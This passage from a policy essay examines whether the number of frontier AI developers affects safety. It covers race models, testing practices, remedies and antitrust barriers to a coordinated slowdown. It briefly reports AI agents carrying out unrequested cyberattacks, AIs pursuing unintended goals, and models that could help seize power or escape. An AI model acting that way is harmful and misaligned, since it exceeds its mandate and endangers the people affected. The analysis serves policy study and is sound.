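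But if the risk of disaster were much lower, and having fewer teams reduced it only from 5% to 4%, an extra 1% chance of abuse would cancel the benefit. People who expect AI to be very hard to control therefore have good reason to want few developers, while people who think the control problem is nearly solved have good reason to worry more about who controls AI. Much of the disagreement about concentration seems to come from this difference.

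### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers during the period when AI takes over most AI research. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

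These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the model so that three competing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The comparison between different numbers of developers is more informative. A developer will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. Both parts of the formula grow with N. A developer bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, and it has more rivals from which to win business.

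In Gan's example, this threshold is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If a single rule governed the pace of all the developers, the threshold would be 0.25%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Removing one of three competitors therefore achieves much less than a common rule. A government that tolerated a duopoly for the sake of safety would accept most of the disadvantages of concentration, and the two remaining developers would still race each other.

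A break-up divides existing chips and staff, unlike the entry of a new developer. Gan assumes that each additional developer has its own full supply of computing power, which fits a new entrant better than a break-up. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan summarises, fits a break-up more closely. In that model, the industry's total resources are fixed, and dividing them among more companies shifts them towards speed.

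Gan also finds that openness can slow the race. If every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, that developers would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too. The model also covers only catastrophes in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, so it leaves out misuse, such as criminals using published research to hack into hospitals.

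Two competitors may also be able to restrain each other without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race if it is far ahead. According to Gan, this model implies that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, probably because of timing. In their 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that meet repeatedly can each keep pausing as long as they see the other pause.

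That is a reason to make developers disclose more about what their internal models can do. It doesn't show how many developers there should be, because the model includes only two developers.

Competition authorities also control only some of the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as one between the United States and China. If that race matters most, merging or dividing American companies would still leave two contestants.

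### Has competition changed what developers do?

The models show how competition could weaken safety but can't show whether it has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can change a developer's incentives, so researchers need to establish competition's effect on safety in each setting.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a game designed by Domingos and Han were more inclined to make unsafe choices. In the game, two players run competing AI companies. A safe choice moves a company forward one step and costs money, while an unsafe choice moves it one and a half steps and adds to the risk of a setback. The game ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize unless the setback occurs. A player two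 steps behind a rival who makes only safe choices can therefore draw level with four unsafe choices.

If companies behave the same way, the most dangerous developer may be the one in third place. Giving that developer better access to chips could then make it more careful, but it would also narrow the leader's margin and might make the leader less careful.

But the players were not running real companies, and the penalty for unsafe choices fell only on the winner, whereas a real catastrophe could harm everyone, including people outside the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had language models play it. The models tended towards extreme strategies and varied less than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players and an even worse one for company boards.

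Evidence from the companies is more relevant and harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days, and linked the cut to competitive pressure. That month OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on.

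Competition has also pushed developers toward safer practices. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to examine developers' work (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly said his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic gave staff from the evaluator METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

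Developers seem willing to copy a rival's precautions when these are visible and cause little delay. They have been more reluctant to promise to stop while others continue, and the White House accord is consistent with this, since it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is an exception, but it is short compared with the few months that often separate the leading developers.

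Executives' statements should carry less weight, because their companies benefit from seeming responsible. Altman told the UN Security Council that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk", according to AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026). Amodei called building AI too fast "reckless", but also warned that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei's warning still confirms that the leader of a frontier developer considers rivals when deciding whether to build at all.

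None of this shows that a more concentrated industry would have tested its models better. A monopolist might have taken more time, or it might have tested less because customers had nowhere else to go. The number of leading developers has also changed too little in two years to allow a comparison. A better study would record how many days of testing each model received, how close a rival was to releasing a similar model, and which faults the developer fixed before launch. If testing got shorter whenever a rival was about to release a model, that would be good evidence of a race. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect some of this data.

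### What each remedy would spread

A remedy's effect on safety depends on what it spreads. In the table below, an organisation has frontier capability if it can train one of the most capable models, or run one without another company's permission. An ordinary API customer doesn't count, because the developer can monitor its use and cut off its access.

| Remedy | Market power | Number of actors with frontier capability | Ease of oversight |
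|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Lower, mainly in cloud computing and distribution | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Easier cloud switching | Slightly lower in cloud computing | Unchanged | Slightly harder if developers spread their work over several clouds |
| API access | Lower in products that use models | Unchanged, though more companies can use the model | Fairly easy, because the developer can monitor customers |
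| Compute access | Lower if the recipients become competitors | Higher if each recipient gets enough chips to train a frontier model | Harder with each new developer, but cloud companies can report large training runs |
| Release of weights | Lower for access to models, with little effect on distribution | Much higher, and permanently so | Very hard |
| Break-up | Lower, depending on where the authority divides the company | Unchanged if models stay in one business, higher if two businesses get them | More companies to inspect, but their contracts leave records |

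Exclusivity bans and cloud-switching rules reduce commercial power without giving anyone a dangerous model. They could eventually help another developer reach the frontier, for instance by making it easier to raise money or find customers, but that developer would still need an enormous number of chips. These measures do almost nothing about the danger of a coup, because a developer could lose half its customers to rivals and still have the only model capable of taking over a country's computer networks.

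API access lets other companies use a model while its developer keeps control of it. This reduces the commercial advantage of owning the model and lets several companies find its faults. API access is safe only if the developer's monitoring works, since a criminal who can get the same answers through the API doesn't need the weights. It also leaves every customer dependent on the same supplier, so competing products may all stop working at once if the developer withdraws the model or a government orders it to.

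Orders to provide access to compute have the least predictable effect, because it depends heavily on how much compute is provided. A few hundred chips would let a university study existing models, perhaps including how to make them safer, while tens of thousands could create another frontier developer. If the recipient were a public laboratory that sells nothing, the order would add an actor with frontier capability but leave the market much as it was. An authority could at least oversee how the compute is used by making access conditional on inspections and requiring the cloud company to report unusually large training runs.

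Releasing weights can also spread capability much further than it spreads commercial power. Open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025, yet three closed developers still received nearly 90% of businesses' spending on models. Customers had contracts with these developers and staff who already knew their products. A forced release of a dangerous model might therefore give its abilities to thousands of people, including some whom no developer would knowingly supply, while the same companies kept most of the revenue.

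The effect of a break-up depends on what the authority separates. Splitting Google's cloud business from its model developer would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, but the developer would have to buy its chips or computing time under a contract. Aguirre suggests that this kind of separation, already used in electricity and railways, could help with third-party reporting. An independent cloud company would have records of the developer's training runs and less reason to hide them. Dividing OpenAI into two model developers, each with a copy of the weights, would immediately create a second frontier developer and a second set of computers to protect. Each half would have fewer chips and a very close rival, which is roughly the situation in which the race models predict the least caution.

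No remedy in the table deals well with a model that a company withholds and that could help it seize power. Leaving the model with one company preserves the danger, and giving it to rivals creates more owners who might misuse it or let it escape. It would be better to give independent evaluators and several branches of government enough access to see what the model can do and who is using it, without giving them the weights. This would reduce the developer's secrecy without adding competitors, but it would need a law written for safety, because a competition authority has no obvious reason to order it.

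## Does competition law stop developers from slowing down together?

Competition law lets a developer slow down on its own, and it lets rivals campaign together for a law that would slow them all. It probably doesn't let them agree among themselves when to train or release their models, even if they sincerely want to prevent a disaster. In Gan's model of the AI race, one rule for every developer makes a catastrophe much less likely, so a legal barrier to such an agreement could leave that risk higher. Four developers already face a lawsuit over their public calls to slow down, and AI companies have asked for an exemption.

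### Agreements and parallel decisions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Unlike the American law on refusals to deal, it applies even when no one has monopoly power. The EU's equivalent, Article 101, lists agreements that limit "technical development" as examples of what it prohibits. An agreement to slow the improvement of AI models fits that description very well.

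A violation requires an agreement, though not necessarily a written one. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, and OpenAI, now under less pressure, spends six more weeks testing its own. Neither has broken the law, even if each expected the other to do so. If their chief executives had agreed on the same delays by phone, both companies would be in serious trouble. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a definite agreement, but it still lets a firm adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. Competition law therefore leaves room for the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm pauses as long as the other does.

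Public statements are harder to classify, because an executive can use a speech to propose a deal. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal to a rival how their price war might end. The FTC treated the offer as unlawful whether or not the rival accepted. It relied on a separate law that only the FTC can enforce, so customers can't sue under it.

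### Can safety justify an agreement?

American courts assess most agreements between rivals under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. An article in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, warns that a pause could fall into this second group. It quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The more precisely developers settle these points, the more their pause looks like a cartel's agreement about when to release products.

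A safety justification might not save the agreement under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies arguably can't weigh lost competition against other kinds of benefit.

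Much would depend on the wording of the agreement. A promise not to release any model that fails a particular hacking test resembles an ordinary product standard, which courts usually assess case by case. A promise not to start a training run before March looks much more like a limit on output, and it would bind even developers whose safeguards were already good.

In the EU, companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission accepted a pact between washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause in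 AI development could resemble either case. Its main benefit would be a lower risk of accidents and misuse. That benefit is harder to measure than savings on electricity, and most of the people who benefited would not be the developers' customers.

### The "pace the frontier" lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He called for outside evaluators and proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement.

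The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in northern California, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

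The claim is weakest on whether there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a similar claim against telephone companies because the complaint described parallel behaviour that each company might have chosen independently. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day is suspicious, but one would also expect it if they were all worried about the same incident. Amodei wrote in his essay that industry-wide coordination still had to happen and that some forms of it would need government support, so the essay is weak evidence that an agreement already existed.

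OpenAI's reply helps the subscribers' case more. Sam Altman wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant only that OpenAI would improve its own safety work. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the subscribers also allege the coordination began months earlier. Private messages from those months would be much better evidence than the executives' public statements.

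The subscribers would also have to prove harm by showing what Claude or ChatGPT could do by now if the companies had not reached the alleged agreement. That is very difficult when developers keep releasing better models. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model is a more concrete slowdown, but Anthropic announced it as its own decision.

The case is less than three months old. Defendants in such cases usually first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge then considers whether the alleged facts make an agreement plausible. Even a weak case may make developers cautious, because a successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States receives three times the actual loss. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month (both invented figures), a year's damages would be $600 million before tripling and $1.8 billion after.

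### The request for an exemption

The idea of an exemption predates Amodei's essay. According to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*) supported a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security risks, which they feared antitrust law might deter.

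Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That would let developers talk, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their own position.

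FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had made a similar accusation three days after the essay. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." According to Law360, another senior US official was more open two days later, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers have little reason to expect an exemption in the EU, given Teresa Ribera's view that competition reduces AI's risks.

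The companies can't count on legislation either. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

An exemption from competition law could make a safer pace possible because no developer would have to slow down alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes this argument for joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, which developers may avoid for fear of an antitrust case even when they are clearly useful. The argument applies even more strongly to a pause, since a developer that stops alone can lose customers every week.

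But a pause that slows every developer equally also preserves their ranking. Amodei's essay presents coordination as a way to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An antitrust lawyer could read this as rivals agreeing to keep their places. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

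An exemption alone might not protect the leaders for long. If they paused for six months while open-weight developers carried on, they could lose their lead of about four months. They would therefore have good reason to want a law that slowed their followers too. This makes Ferguson's point about the combination of requests persuasive, because an exemption would let the leaders stop competing with one another and regulation might stop anyone else from overtaking them.

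Arguably, limits on speed could also reduce concentration by making it harder for a developer to turn a short lead into a lasting one. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the building of better AI. To reduce concentration, the limit would have to apply to models used inside a company as well as those on sale.

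If Congress granted an exemption, it could reduce the danger to competition by covering only specified safety subjects, requiring a government official to attend, admitting any willing developer, and setting an early expiry date. Companies would still have to compete on price and could not discuss customers. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed any exemption, partly because Congress might write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete. Several would welcome guidance from the agencies instead.

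### Routes that need no exemption

The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. The safest route legally is for a government to set the rules. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals, and obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

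Government rules can still entrench large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. A rule that applied only to models above a capability threshold would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

The White House accord of September is a less secure arrangement because it is voluntary. It also covers board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president's approval doesn't make everything the six companies do together lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme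 by showing that officials had known about and approved it, because no law had authorised it.

Developers could also work through an independent standards body, as one of the Chamber's experts recommended, but incumbents could capture it. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel tubing for electrical cables had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Court denied them the legal protection that lobbyists enjoy. An AI standards body would be less likely to favour the leaders if small developers, customers and independent researchers had enough votes to block a rule.

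Sharing information carries fairly little legal risk if developers share only what they need for safety. They can exchange methods for testing models, descriptions of new attacks and reports of accidents, but should keep prices, release dates and training schedules to themselves. An outside evaluator could collect sensitive results and pass on only the general lessons. A 1984 law also limits the liability of American companies that register a joint research project to actual rather than triple damages, and requires courts to assess the project under the rule of reason. If the participants learned how to prevent a dangerous fault and other developers did not, sharing would entrench the participants. They could avoid this by publishing their findings, except for details that would help attackers.

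Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents customers from suing. Replies are also slow, though in 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests related to Covid-19 within seven days. The department publishes its letters, so a small developer can copy an approved plan without paying lawyers to design one.

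General guidance would help more companies at once. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Another Lawfare article suggests that the agencies reinstate and update the guidelines, and make clear that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help with joint testing, but it wouldn't make an agreement to delay products lawful.

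The remaining option is for each developer to pause alone, as Anthropic has done. This does the least to entrench the developer that pauses, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. For the same reason, developers will probably keep such pauses short. A developer can reduce the legal risk by tying the pause to its own safety tests. If it instead announces that it will pause for as long as its rivals do, the announcement starts to look like an offer to coordinate.
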